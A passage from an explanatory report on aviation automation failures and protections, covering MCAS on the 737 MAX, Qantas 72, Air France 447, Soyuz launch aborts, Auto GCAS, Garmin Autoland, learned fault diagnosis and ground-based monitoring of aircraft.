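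Engineers also had no accepted way to check such an assumption. A joint study by the FAA and industry noted in 2002 that they lacked methods to estimate how likely people were to make an error with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019 and asked the FAA to develop them and require their use. It also asked for design standards, and later a requirement, for tools that tell pilots which action to take first when several alerts appear together.

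The NTSB based its criticism on preliminary accident reports, but the criticism concerns an omission from the simulator tests and doesn't depend on whether the pilots could have flown better. It is less certain that a diagnostic tool would have saved either aircraft, though Besi, the spacecraft aid, helped operators most when malfunctions overlapped.

### What has changed on the MAX by 2026

Boeing first rewrote MCAS. According to Air101 (2019), an FAA official told Congress that the system could no longer operate if the two vanes differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it could act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The vanes differed by far more than 5.5 degrees on both accident flights. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* adds that pilots can always overcome the rewritten system's maximum push with the control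 column.

These changes improve the sensing and reduce the automation's authority. Losing MCAS for the rest of a flight does little harm, because it matters only in unusual manoeuvres close to a stall. The aircraft would handle slightly worse in those manoeuvres, but it will almost certainly never encounter them. A false activation, however, could be fatal. In terms of the earlier action threshold, C_false is enormous and C_miss is small, so MCAS should act only on very strong evidence.

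The rewritten software did not deal with the confusing alerts. A disagreement between the two vanes does not show which one is wrong, and a false reading from either still shakes the column and distorts the airspeed and altitude on its side of the cockpit. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes further changes to address this. Five software monitors compare each vane's behaviour with what is expected at that moment. For example, a healthy vane swings briefly to a high value as the aircraft lifts off, then settles near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. If a bird hits a vane, the vane may swing to a very high value and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice.

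If a vane fails one of these checks, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, which reduces the number of symptoms the crew faces. An "AOA FAIL" message gives them a diagnosis by identifying the left or right vane. As a manual backup, the pilots also have a switch to stop the column shaking if a bad reading gets past the monitors.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation for angle-of-attack sensor failures, and they say the monitors would have caught every one. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the manufacturer, and the article does not give the number of failures. It also does not include how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane, which the same records could show. A pilot would need both the missed-fault rate and the false-alarm rate to decide whether to trust the message.

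The regulatory timetable is slow. In December 2022 Congress waived a deadline for the MAX 7 and MAX 10 to meet a newer standard for cockpit alerts, and required retrofits in return, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. The retrofit deadlines run from the FAA's certification of the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, which CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), one year after that certification the FAA may no longer issue an airworthiness certificate for a new MAX without the angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed alerts. After three years, no MAX may operate without them.

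AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* gives the resulting deadlines as October 2027 for new aircraft and October 2029 for existing ones, almost eleven years after the Lion Air accident. The FAA certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after requiring updated flight-control software and crew alerting (FAA, 2026). For now, much of the MAX fleet flies with the safer MCAS but without an alert that identifies the failed vane. That alert covers only one type of sensor, and the NTSB asked for far broader diagnostic tools.

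### Qantas 72: a filter with a gap

On 7 October 2008, bad data from one air data unit led an Airbus A330's flight control computers to pitch the aircraft nose-down. The A330 has three angle-of-attack vanes, each connected to its own air data unit, so the computers should have been able to reject a single bad reading.

Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending brief false values, or spikes, to other systems. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011). At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. A second, milder pitch-down followed within a few minutes.

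The computers normally used the average of the first and second vanes, which sit on opposite sides of the nose, and used the third for comparison. They filtered the readings roughly as follows:

1. They found the middle value of the three readings and compared the others with it.
2. If one of the first two readings was too far from the middle value, they stopped using the live average and held the last good one for 1.2 seconds.
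3. If the reading stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. If the reading returned to normal sooner, they kept the unit, and went back to the live average when the 1.2 seconds were over.

This logic handles a vane that sticks or drifts, because the error lasts long enough for the computers to reject the unit. It also handles a single spike, which ends while the computers are still using the held value. It fails if a second spike is present 1.2 seconds after the first, because the computers return to live data at the end of step 4 and use the false value.

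Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and one of the first two vanes spikes to 50. Their average is then 26 degrees, far beyond a normal angle in cruise, and the protection against stalling lowers the nose. The middle value of all three readings (50, 2 and 2) is still 2 degrees, so the computers had enough information to ignore the spike. Averaging is normally reasonable because combining readings from both sides of the nose reduces the error when the aircraft is flying slightly sideways, but it is a poor choice when one reading may be wildly wrong.

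The filter also kept no useful record of earlier spikes, so a unit could send one after another without being rejected, as long as none lasted a full second. A rule that counted spikes would have given the computers two minutes of evidence against this unit before the aircraft pitched down. It would sometimes reject a unit over a harmless glitch, but the aircraft had two other units.

The ATSB's report, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, calls the algorithm generally very effective but says it could not manage spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The QF72 pitch-down was the only one known to have this cause in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Testers would have been unlikely to find the flaw by chance, because they would have had to think of repeated spikes and then try different intervals between them.

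The pilots could see that something was wrong before the aircraft pitched down, because the autopilot had disconnected and they were receiving many warnings and cautions. Most of these were spurious, and none indicated that a faulty unit was about to move the elevators. The captain pulled back on his sidestick when the nose dropped. The computers' command lasted less than two seconds, but that was long enough to throw people without seat belts against the ceiling. The captain could help to recover the flight path, but nobody could have diagnosed the fault and overridden the command in time to prevent the injuries.

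The ATSB reports that Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit would not affect it. The redesign made better use of the sensors already fitted, and it worked without anyone knowing what made the unit produce the spikes. Investigators never determined the cause, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*.

As an interim remedy, Airbus also told A330 pilots after the accident to switch the affected unit off completely if certain fault messages appeared. In December 2008 a unit on another Qantas A330 malfunctioned in the same area. The crew followed the new procedure and returned to Perth without a pitch-down. This one case does not establish that the procedure prevented an upset, since most malfunctions of this kind would not have caused one. But the procedure did give the pilots a clear cue and a simple action they could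 finish before the rare dangerous combination occurred.

### JetBlue 1230 and the A320 fleet

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark on autopilot when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather, according to the NTSB description reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

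The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), and one can take over from the other. The BEA's preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, says that the aircraft pitched down about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, likely during a switchover between these computers. If so, the redundancy worked in that a second computer took control, but the aircraft still pitched down before or during the switchover.

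Airbus announced in late November 2025 that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that a large part of the A320 family, around 6,000 aircraft, could be affected. The European regulator ordered airlines to correct the affected computers before carrying passengers again. Most aircraft needed an earlier version of the software reinstalled, which took a few hours, while some older ones needed different hardware. The directive, quoted by AeroInside, also forbade airlines to put an affected computer back into a corrected aircraft.

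The order was a precaution taken before the investigation had finished. The NTSB published its preliminary report on 29 January 2026, and such reports describe an event without determining its cause. Radiation can change a value stored in a computer's memory, so the explanation is physically plausible, but it is hard to prove for a particular flight because the particle leaves no damage to examine. The precaution was still easy to justify, because it took only a few hours of maintenance per aircraft and a stronger pitch-down at low altitude might do far more harm.

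As on Qantas 72, the pilots had no realistic chance to prevent the injuries. The autopilot, which was still working, served as the backup and corrected the flight path without having to diagnose why the nose had dropped.

### Air France 447: the computer hands over

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The automation had detected the false data, rejected it and given control to the pilots.

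The first was the loss of reliable airspeed, probably because ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators as describing a "temporary inconsistency" between the measured speeds. The probes recovered within about a minute. This was a common-cause failure because all three could ice up together, but their readings differed enough for the computers to detect the disagreement.

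In the second step, the flight control system rejected the air data, disengaged the autopilot and automatic thrust control, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against leaving the safe range of flight, as Flight Safety Foundation explains. The system was designed to do this, because an autopilot that keeps flying on bad airspeed data could do a great deal of harm. But the pilots lost stall protection just as they had to start flying by hand, at night and at high altitude, where the controls respond differently.

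In the third step, the screen displayed one failure message after another about the systems that had lost their data. The NTSB cites the BEA's conclusion that the crew could not use these messages to diagnose the blocked probes quickly or connect what they saw with the right procedure. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed and acted on it, but they showed the crew a list of the consequences instead.

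When the autopilot disconnected, the captain was on his rest break and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and neither had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and slowed. It left its safe flight range less than a minute after the disconnection, before the captain returned.

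The aircraft was still flyable when the automation disconnected. Holding roughly the same pitch and thrust would have kept it safe until the probes cleared, whatever the cause of the bad readings. The crew therefore needed very little diagnosis, only to know that the airspeed was unreliable and to remember this simple default.

A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. It stopped because the measured airspeed had fallen so low that the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action appeared to make things worse.

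The pilots had more than four minutes between the disconnection and the impact, and they could have overridden any of the automation. It was not counteracting their inputs, as MCAS did on the MAX. Taking authority away from the computer therefore could not have been the remedy, because control had already passed to the pilots.

The remedies mostly concerned sensors and training, and to a lesser extent alerts. Airlines replaced the aircraft's probes with a type less prone to icing, and training began to include manual flying at high altitude and stall recovery. The BEA also recommended that European regulators study a dedicated warning for when this kind of monitoring takes effect. According to the NTSB, the response was classified as only "partially adequate", and the recommendation was closed in February 2019. The second MAX accident happened a month later. Its crew also had many alerts,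 but none identified the faulty sensor.

### Whether a human backup makes automatic errors tolerable

Certification takes into account that pilots can catch automatic errors, and we can calculate how reliably they would need to do so. Aviation guidance generally allows a failure that destroys the aircraft no more than once in a billion flight hours, and a "major" failure up to once in 100,000. Suppose an automatic error occurs once in 100,000 hours and would destroy the aircraft unless the pilots stopped it. To meet the one-in-a-billion limit, they would have to stop it in all but one of every 10,000 cases. If better engineering made the error a hundred times rarer, they could fail once in 100 cases and still meet the limit.

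None of the evidence on crews supports a failure rate of one in 10,000 for an unfamiliar emergency. Pilots train regularly for the decision to reject a take-off, yet even in the best period the FAA's analysts found, about one in 500 startling engine symptoms during the fast part of the take-off run led to a late rejected take-off. The task is different, so that rate does not carry over directly, but it would have to be 20 times lower to match one in 10,000. One failure in 100 is much more believable, at least when the symptoms are clear and the crew has a few minutes.

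The calculation also assumes that the pilot's judgement is independent of the automation's error, and often it is not. The faulty vane that triggered MCAS on Lion Air 610 also shook the captain's control column and corrupted his airspeed and altitude readings, so none of these cues was an independent check on the automation. The first officer's instruments gave correct, independent readings throughout the flight, but the crew had no indication of which side to trust. Naming the failed vane saves time and also shows the pilots which data the fault has not affected.

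One can fairly object that these accidents are a biased sample. The Lion Air crew who landed safely are in the record only because the next flight crashed. French investigators found more than a dozen earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed data at altitude, and those crews kept control, even though many did not follow the procedure exactly. Human backup evidently works much of the time. Without it, some of those incidents would have become accidents unless the automation had also been better at flying without reliable airspeed data.

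But this is an argument for having pilots as well as fault-tolerant automation, and it doesn't justify letting the automation fail more often because pilots are there. In the two sudden pitch-downs, the useful human precaution was for passengers to keep their seat belts fastened. On the MAX, comparing the readings from two vanes would have kept MCAS from acting on either accident flight, leaving the pilots with a false stall warning and a flyable aircraft. That is still an emergency, but a crew can take 220 seconds to find the answer.

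## Service records of systems that diagnose and act without the crew

A crew cannot spend 220 seconds on a turbine that is about to break apart or a rocket that has started to tumble, so engineers have long given automation the authority to act on such dangers without asking the crew. The table covers five of these protections. The last two are included only for comparison, because they respond more to a dangerous flight path or an incapacitated pilot than to a broken component.

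| System | Trigger | Action | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine overspeed protection | A shaft turns faster than its limit | Cuts the fuel | Usually not |
| Load reduction device (737 MAX engines) | The fan is badly unbalanced | Disconnects the fan from its supports | No |
| Soyuz launch abort | The rocket leaves its planned attitude, or another limit is broken | Pulls the capsule away from the rocket | Not the crew |
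| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | The aircraft is about to hit terrain | Rolls upright and pulls up | Yes |
| Emergency landing system | Someone presses a button, or the system detects an emergency | Flies to an airport and lands | Yes |

### Engine controllers

On most modern jet engines, the thrust lever has no mechanical connection to the fuel valve. An electronic engine controller, usually a computer with two channels, reads the lever's position along with the engine's speeds, temperatures and pressures, and sets the fuel flow. It can also handle some faults by itself, relighting the engine if the flame goes out, switching channels if one fails, and cutting the fuel if a shaft overspeeds. A turbine that suddenly loses its load can reach a dangerous speed before a pilot has worked out what is wrong.

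The harm from a false shutdown depends on where the aircraft is. Some Boeing aircraft have a protection that shuts down an engine producing far more thrust than the pilot has commanded, but it works only on the ground. It is suspected of shutting down both engines of an All Nippon Airways 787 just after the aircraft landed at Osaka in January 2019. Nobody was hurt, and a tug could move the aircraft, but the same false alarm in flight would have left it without thrust from either engine.

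Controllers also depend on their sensors. The LEAP engines on the 737 MAX and many Airbus A320neos, made by CFM International, have needed several corrections. A directive on the US Department of Transportation website ordered airlines to replace certain control software on the MAX's version, the LEAP-1B, after six aborted take-offs. For the Airbus version, the LEAP-1A, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; CFM International, S.A. Engines* replaces a 2018 order on control software. The European directive, EASA (2026), covers a heated pressure-sensing unit as well as new software. The heater evaporates moisture that could freeze, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Orders Software and Hardware Fixes for CFM Jet Engines* (2025), a summary of the FAA's proposal. Better sensors were also part of the remedy after probes iced up on Air France 447.

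These directives record some of the failures, but most successes go uncounted because there is little to investigate when a controller relights an engine within seconds. Controllers have run airliner engines for decades, which is good evidence that they work, but it does not give a rate of false alarms per successful intervention.

### Smoke in the 737 MAX

The load reduction device on the LEAP-1B is mechanical and requires no diagnosis. If a bird strike or broken blade leaves the fan badly unbalanced, the device disconnects the fan so that the shaking does less damage to the engine and airframe. According to a CFM document reported by FlightGlobal, the device also opens an oil sump. The oil produces thick smoke when it reaches hot parts of the engine. The engines also supply the aircraft's air, with the left one normally feeding the cockpit and the right one the cabin.

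The device activated on two Southwest Airlines flights in 2023. In March, a bird strike after take-off from Havana filled the cabin with smoke. In December, an eagle went into the left engine of an aircraft leaving New Orleans, and smoke reached the cockpit. Both aircraft landed safely.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* on the New Orleans flight shows how little time the pilots had. They felt a thump, violent shaking and a loss of thrust, and received an engine fire warning. The captain diagnosed the problem well enough to call for the checklist for an engine fire or severe damage. As the first officer worked through the steps, smoke filled the cockpit. He could not see the captain clearly, and both pilots stopped to put on masks. The captain thought he might have to fly using only the head-up display.

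A valve between the engine and the air-conditioning system can keep the smoke out. It closes when a pilot cuts off the engine or pulls the engine's fire switch. It also closes automatically when the engine's core slows below 62% of its rated speed, which happened about 15 seconds after the bird strike. The captain said the smoke cleared rapidly after the first officer pulled the fire switch, but the valve may already have closed by then, so it is unclear from his account how much the crew's action helped. If an engine's core stayed above 62%, the engine would keep supplying smoke until somebody acted.

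Fifteen seconds was too long, because the pilots estimated that smoke filled the cockpit within five seconds of appearing, according to NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (2026). FAA investigators thought that smoke from the left engine could cut visibility to five inches in 30 seconds. In the sleep-inertia trial, even the rested A320 crews, who could see the engine fire button, took almost a minute to press it.

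In October 2024 the FAA's accident investigators called for an emergency change to procedures so that crews would take off with at least the left engine's air supply to the cabin system switched off. Other versions included drawing air from the auxiliary power unit up to about 3,000 feet, according to the trade site FODNews. Such a procedure would protect the cockpit without anyone having to recognise the fault, because the crew would set the switches before any bird strike.

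The drawback is that crews would have to do this on every take-off. In November 2024 the FAA's Corrective Action Review Board declined to require it, arguing that this would add to pilots' workload and could create new risks. The board preferred a permanent redesign through the normal rulemaking process.

Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on numbers that nobody seems to have. FODNews compares the two events with millions of flights. If the device activates once in a million take-offs, the procedure is worthwhile only when one activation with the normal air supply does over a million times as much harm as the extra steps do on an average take-off. That could be true if smoke might cause a crash and the extra steps were nearly harmless, but not if one crew in several million mishandled the switches and lost control.

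The US Department of Transportation's inspector general examined the decision in *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events*, published in April 2026, and found that the FAA had followed its policy but needed to do more. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue*, the board had not addressed all the concerns of the accident investigators, who had complained that the risk assessment "relied too heavily on human judgement" and might not be conservative enough. The FAA accepted the inspector general's recommendations but defended the board's process.

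Under the planned software change, the engine controller will protect the air supply by closing the valve when it detects that the load reduction device has activated, without waiting for the core to slow down or the crew to act. NTSB's *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* concludes that this would probably close the valve sooner, let in less smoke and reduce the crew's workload.

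This is a good candidate for automatic action under the earlier action threshold. If the controller closes the valve needlessly, the aircraft loses one of its two main air supplies, but the other engine can still provide air. If the controller waits for confirmation, the pilots may lose sight of their instruments just after take-off. Even modest evidence of activation would therefore justify closing the valve.

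*LEAP-1B Engine Aviation Propulsion (LEAP-1B) Engine Load Reduction Device (LRD) update*, from the Australian pilots' union AFAP, says that at least some Airbus fleets already have software that closes the valve immediately during severe vibration of this kind. But in April 2025 American Airlines warned its A320neo pilots that they too could face smoke, and reminded them to discharge the engine's fire extinguisher, which closes the valve. The software may therefore not be on every Airbus, or may not keep out all the smoke.

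The new software for the MAX was still in development in May 2026, according to a manufacturers' spokesman quoted by WFTV. The inspector general expected the design to be ready during 2026 and installed across the affected fleet by mid-2028, more than four years after the New Orleans flight. US airlines had 612 affected MAX aircraft in May 2025, and Boeing keeps delivering more. The FAA did not mention the smoke fix in its August 2026 statement on certifying the MAX 7, but the aircraft may still have it.

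Until then, protection depends on the crew. Boeing has revised its manuals, and American and Southwest told pilots in February 2025 to treat such an event as severe engine damage, which means completing three checklists. But the inspector general heard that some pilots might not know about the problem, and found that simulators did not adequately reproduce the device's effects or the smoke. In many simulator sessions, the instructor only announces that the cockpit is filling with smoke. The New Orleans captain, a check pilot, said that such training had not prepared him for the surprise and adrenaline. He thought the flight would have been extremely challenging at night or in cloud.

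No further activations were known as of January 2026. This suggests that the device rarely activates, but it does not show how the next crew would cope if it did.

### Soyuz MS-10 and automatic launch abort

On 11 October 2018 the Soyuz MS-10 spacecraft took off from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, carrying Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague. About two minutes later, the rocket's four side boosters were due to drop away. One failed to swing clear and struck the central stage, and the rocket lost control of its attitude.

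The abort system separated the capsule and fired solid-fuel motors to carry it away from the rocket. The rocket had already dropped its escape tower, as planned, so the system used motors on the fairing around the spacecraft. The capsule then fell in a steep arc that subjected the crew to almost seven times normal gravity. It landed by parachute about 20 minutes after launch, and both men were unhurt.

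Russian investigators later found that workers had damaged a separation sensor on the booster during assembly, so a vent that should have pushed the booster away did not open. The abort system could act without this diagnosis because it monitors conditions that make a rocket unsafe whatever their cause, such as a large deviation from the planned attitude or a loss of engine pressure. A crew could not have traced the sensor fault in the time available, and knowing about it would not have changed the response.

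Soyuz crews have needed an abort three times, in 1975, 1983 and 2018, and all six people survived. In 1983 a fire on the launch pad burned through the wiring before the automatic system could act. Ground controllers could back up the system only because they had a separate way to send the abort command, by radio. The capsule escaped seconds before the rocket exploded.

Early in the programme, in December 1966, the abort system of an uncrewed Soyuz activated falsely on the launch pad. The engines had shut down at ignition and workers had returned to make the rocket safe, but the abort system was still switched on. Its gyroscopes held a fixed direction in space while the Earth, turning 15 degrees an hour, carried the rocket round. After nearly half an hour the difference had reached about seven degrees, and the system reacted as though the rocket were tipping over. The escape motors fired and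 set the rocket alight, and the explosion killed at least one worker.

The gyroscopes had measured the angle correctly, but the limit made sense only in flight. The default action was also no longer safe, because people were standing beside the rocket. An automatic protection system therefore needs reliable logic for switching itself on and off, as well as for detecting danger.

### Taking over from the pilot

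The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops fighter pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. It uses the aircraft's GPS position and a digital terrain map to predict whether a recovery manoeuvre would still clear the terrain. If recovery is about to become impossible, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot does not have to act but can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

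Auto GCAS takes control only at almost the last moment. A pilot attacking a ground target may fly low and steeply on purpose, so an early trigger would often interrupt a controlled manoeuvre. A pilot who has still not pulled up at the last moment is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted. As with automatic braking in cars, a system that acts by itself can activate later than one that only warns.

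The clearest successes involve pilots who could not have saved themselves. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it, and the pilot survived.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system, Auto GCAS, since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The laboratory also states that collisions with the ground account for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The 98% figure describes what the system should be able to do, and checking it against service would require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, which a list of saves does not include.

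Neither count covers needless activations, although avoiding them was a design requirement. Air Combat Command says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an F-16 made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of earlier flight tests. Test crews deliberately provoked those recoveries, so they show that the manoeuvre works but not how often it interrupts ordinary flying.

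Garmin's Autoland, made for light aircraft, takes over a much longer task. It chooses an airport, flies there and lands. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, and it can start by itself. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 near Denver. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reproduces Garmin's statement confirming the activation.

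The aircraft had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers, and it suddenly lost cabin pressure. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged. Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) cites the operator as saying that both remained conscious and capable throughout. Some early reports had wrongly suggested that the system rescued an incapacitated crew. An FAA statement carried by ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) says the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control.

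The landing shows that Autoland can bring a real aircraft down safely after a real fault, but the pilots might well have landed safely without it. They were still sensible to leave it engaged, because after a loss of pressure, lack of oxygen may impair pilots without their noticing. The pilots were on the loop, with enough time to supervise the system and take over if something looked wrong.

### Diagnosis that a computer has learned from data

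All these protections follow rules that engineers wrote. In machine-learned diagnosis, engineers instead give a program many sensor records from healthy and faulty machines, and the program adjusts its calculations until it can tell the two apart. It can detect combinations of small changes that nobody would have thought to write into a rule.

In aviation in 2025 and 2026, the established use of learned programs is in maintenance. They flag parts that seem to be wearing out, usually days or weeks before a failure, and engineers decide whether to replace them. Nobody appears to have published a service record for a learned program with authority to shut down an airliner's engine. Even the newest protections on the MAX, the vane monitors and the planned valve software, check for specific conditions that engineers chose.

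A fault missing from the training data is a particular problem for these programs. Suppose a program has learned to recognise three faults: a leaking valve, a worn pump and a broken sensor. It gives each a score for how well the readings fit, then converts the scores to probabilities that must add up to 100%. A common formula raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total. Now an unfamiliar fault produces scores of 3, 1 and 0:

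- leaking valve: 20.1 / 23.8 = 84%
- worn pump: 2.7 / 23.8 = 11%
- broken sensor: 1 / 23.8 = 4%

The program reports a leaking valve with 84% confidence, although none of its three possible answers is right. The 84% means only that a leaking valve fits better than the other two answers, but a pilot would probably read it as an 84% chance that the valve is leaking.

Engineers can add a second program that measures how far the readings lie from anything in the training data and reports "unknown fault" when the distance exceeds a limit they set. This helps, but a strict limit leaves familiar faults undiagnosed when they look slightly unusual, while a loose one still allows new faults to be misdiagnosed. The most dangerous faults are also rare, so there are few examples to test the program on. Healthy flights are plentiful, so a program can learn what normal looks like and detect a departure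 from it, but this does not identify the fault.

Written rules can have gaps too, as those in Draphys and the A330's spike filter did. An engineer can look for gaps in written rules by reading them, but mostly has to find those in a learned program by testing it. This makes it harder to justify giving a learned program authority over an engine.

An "unknown fault" message would be more useful if it led to an action that is safe whatever the cause. The Soyuz abort system already works this way, without identifying the broken part.

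### What the successful systems share

Engineers automated overspeed protection, launch aborts and ground-collision avoidance because the time to act is short. Automation can also succeed when there is more time, as on the King Air flight, where the pilots had time to consider taking over. Autoland exists because there may be no pilot fit to act.

A clear signal and a safe default action matter more. Shaft speed and rocket attitude indicate the danger almost directly, so the automation has little to infer. Pulling up or leaving a failing rocket is also the right response to problems with many causes. The original MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack vane and repeatedly trimmed the nose down, so it had neither a clear signal nor a safe default action.

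The load reduction device acted on a clear signal, and its action was safe for the engine, but its designers had not dealt with how that action could affect the air in the cockpit. In 1966, a default action on a Soyuz also endangered the workers beside it. Any assessment of a default action therefore has to include its effects on the rest of the vehicle and everyone nearby.

### Counting false activations

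Published counts of saves can make very different systems look equally good because they leave out the aircraft lost to needless activations. Suppose two systems each save 12 aircraft in ten years, but one activates needlessly 20 times and the other 20,000 times. If one needless activation in 2,000 destroys an aircraft, the expected losses are 0.01 aircraft for the first system and 10 for the second, leaving net savings of about 12 and 2.

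For Auto GCAS, the missing number is probably less worrying than this example suggests. The Air Force investigates crashes, so a false activation that destroyed an F-16 would be hard to overlook. Milder harm is much easier to miss. A needless pull-up might spoil a training exercise, or lead a pilot to distrust the system and switch it off before a flight when it is needed.

Counting saves also requires judging what would have happened if the system had not acted. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a dive, but much harder when the pilot was already starting to pull up, or in the case of the King Air crew. Engine controllers have the opposite problem, because the count includes an aborted take-off but none of their everyday successes.

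Operators could fill much of this gap from data that aircraft already record. For each activation, they would need to establish whether the danger was real and whether a person had already begun to respond. They would also need total flight hours to turn the counts into rates. A regulator could then compare automatic protections with crews on the same terms, including how often each acted when there was no danger.

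## Experience with monitoring and diagnosis from the ground

Staff at an airline's maintenance centre have each aircraft's history, can telephone the manufacturer's specialists and do not have to fly the aircraft while they diagnose a fault. But they usually see only a small part of the data the aircraft produces.

### What reaches the ground from an airliner

Ground staff get three kinds of information from an airliner in flight. An on-board computer takes snapshots of engine readings, typically at take-off, in the climb and in cruise, and sends them as short reports. When the aircraft's maintenance computer logs a fault, it may also send the fault message to the ground. The pilots can also call by radio or satellite telephone. Most of the written messages go through ACARS, a text-messaging system for aircraft that dates from the 1970s.

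Airlines still mostly send summaries during flight and download the full recording after landing. A modern flight data recorder may store 1,024 values of 12 bits each second, or 12,288 bits. That is more than five times the capacity of an original ACARS radio channel, which carries 2,400 bits per second and is shared among all the aircraft using it. Newer satellite links are fast enough to carry the full data.

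Air France 447 transmitted 24 maintenance messages in its last few minutes, including one about disagreeing airspeeds. The messages were meant for the mechanics who would meet the aircraft in Paris, and nobody was reading them to help the crew. One message named the pitot probes, so a specialist reading them might have had a better clue to the cause than the pilots, whose screen listed the fault's consequences. Any advice would still have had to reach the crew within about four minutes.

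### Finding slow deterioration

Snapshots are good enough for faults that develop over weeks. Suppose a small air leak makes an engine's exhaust 10 degrees hotter than it should be, while ordinary variation between flights has a standard deviation of 10 degrees. One hot reading is weak evidence of a leak, because a healthy engine would run at least that far above its average on about one flight in six. Averaging 25 flights reduces the standard deviation to 10/√25, or 2 degrees, so a 10-degree rise is five standard deviations. At four flights a day, 25 flights take about six days. Engineers can also compare the two engines of one aircraft, which have flown through the same weather, or an engine with hundreds of others of its type.

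The crew cannot use this method because the evidence is spread across multiple flights. The method also works only when the fault leaves enough time for diagnosis and affects a measured quantity.

Even weeks of warning are not always enough for ground teams to diagnose a fault. On 9 February 2024 both engines of a Challenger charter jet, Hop-A-Jet flight 823, stopped within moments of each other near Naples, Florida, and both pilots died in the crash. *Plane that crashed on busy Florida highway had engine problems* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the NTSB concluded salt air had corroded both engines. Twenty-five days earlier, both engines had failed to start properly, which can be a sign of corrosion. The operator consulted the manufacturer and worked on the engines for several days, but stopped investigating once they started normally, and the aircraft made 33 more flights.

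The operator had plenty of time and expert advice, but a corroded engine could start as normally as a healthy one. Comparing the two engines might not have helped either, since both had corroded. After the manufacturer required inspections of similar engines, operators removed seven from service.

### Laredo: a diagnosis by telephone

On 16 June 2026 a Cessna Citation Latitude, a twin-engined business jet operated by NetJets, left Los Cabos in Mexico for Austin, Texas. It crashed on a highway in Laredo, killing one passenger. The NTSB's preliminary report gives this sequence of events.

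| Stage | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the flight | The pilots notice a vibration and humming they have not met before, and telephone the duty manager. Maintenance control joins the call |
| During the call | A message appears: "BOTH ON ADC 1". The maintenance controller suggests a cooling fan behind the instrument panel |
| End of the call | A checklist clears the message. Crew and ground staff agree to continue to Austin and log the vibration after landing |
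| Near the US border | Two messages indicate low fuel pressure on the right side |
| About 3 minutes later | Messages report that an electrical unit on the right side and the right windshield heating have failed |
| About 11 minutes after that | A message indicates a low fuel level on the right side |
| On final approach to Laredo | The right engine flames out, followed a few seconds later by the left |

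The pilots seem to have been the first to suggest a fan, telling the duty manager that it sounded as if a fan were on and that they could feel it in the dashboard. As AVweb (2026) points out, support staff know only what the crew tells them, and here their diagnosis largely repeated the crew's description. The NTSB mentions no aircraft data reaching support staff during the call.

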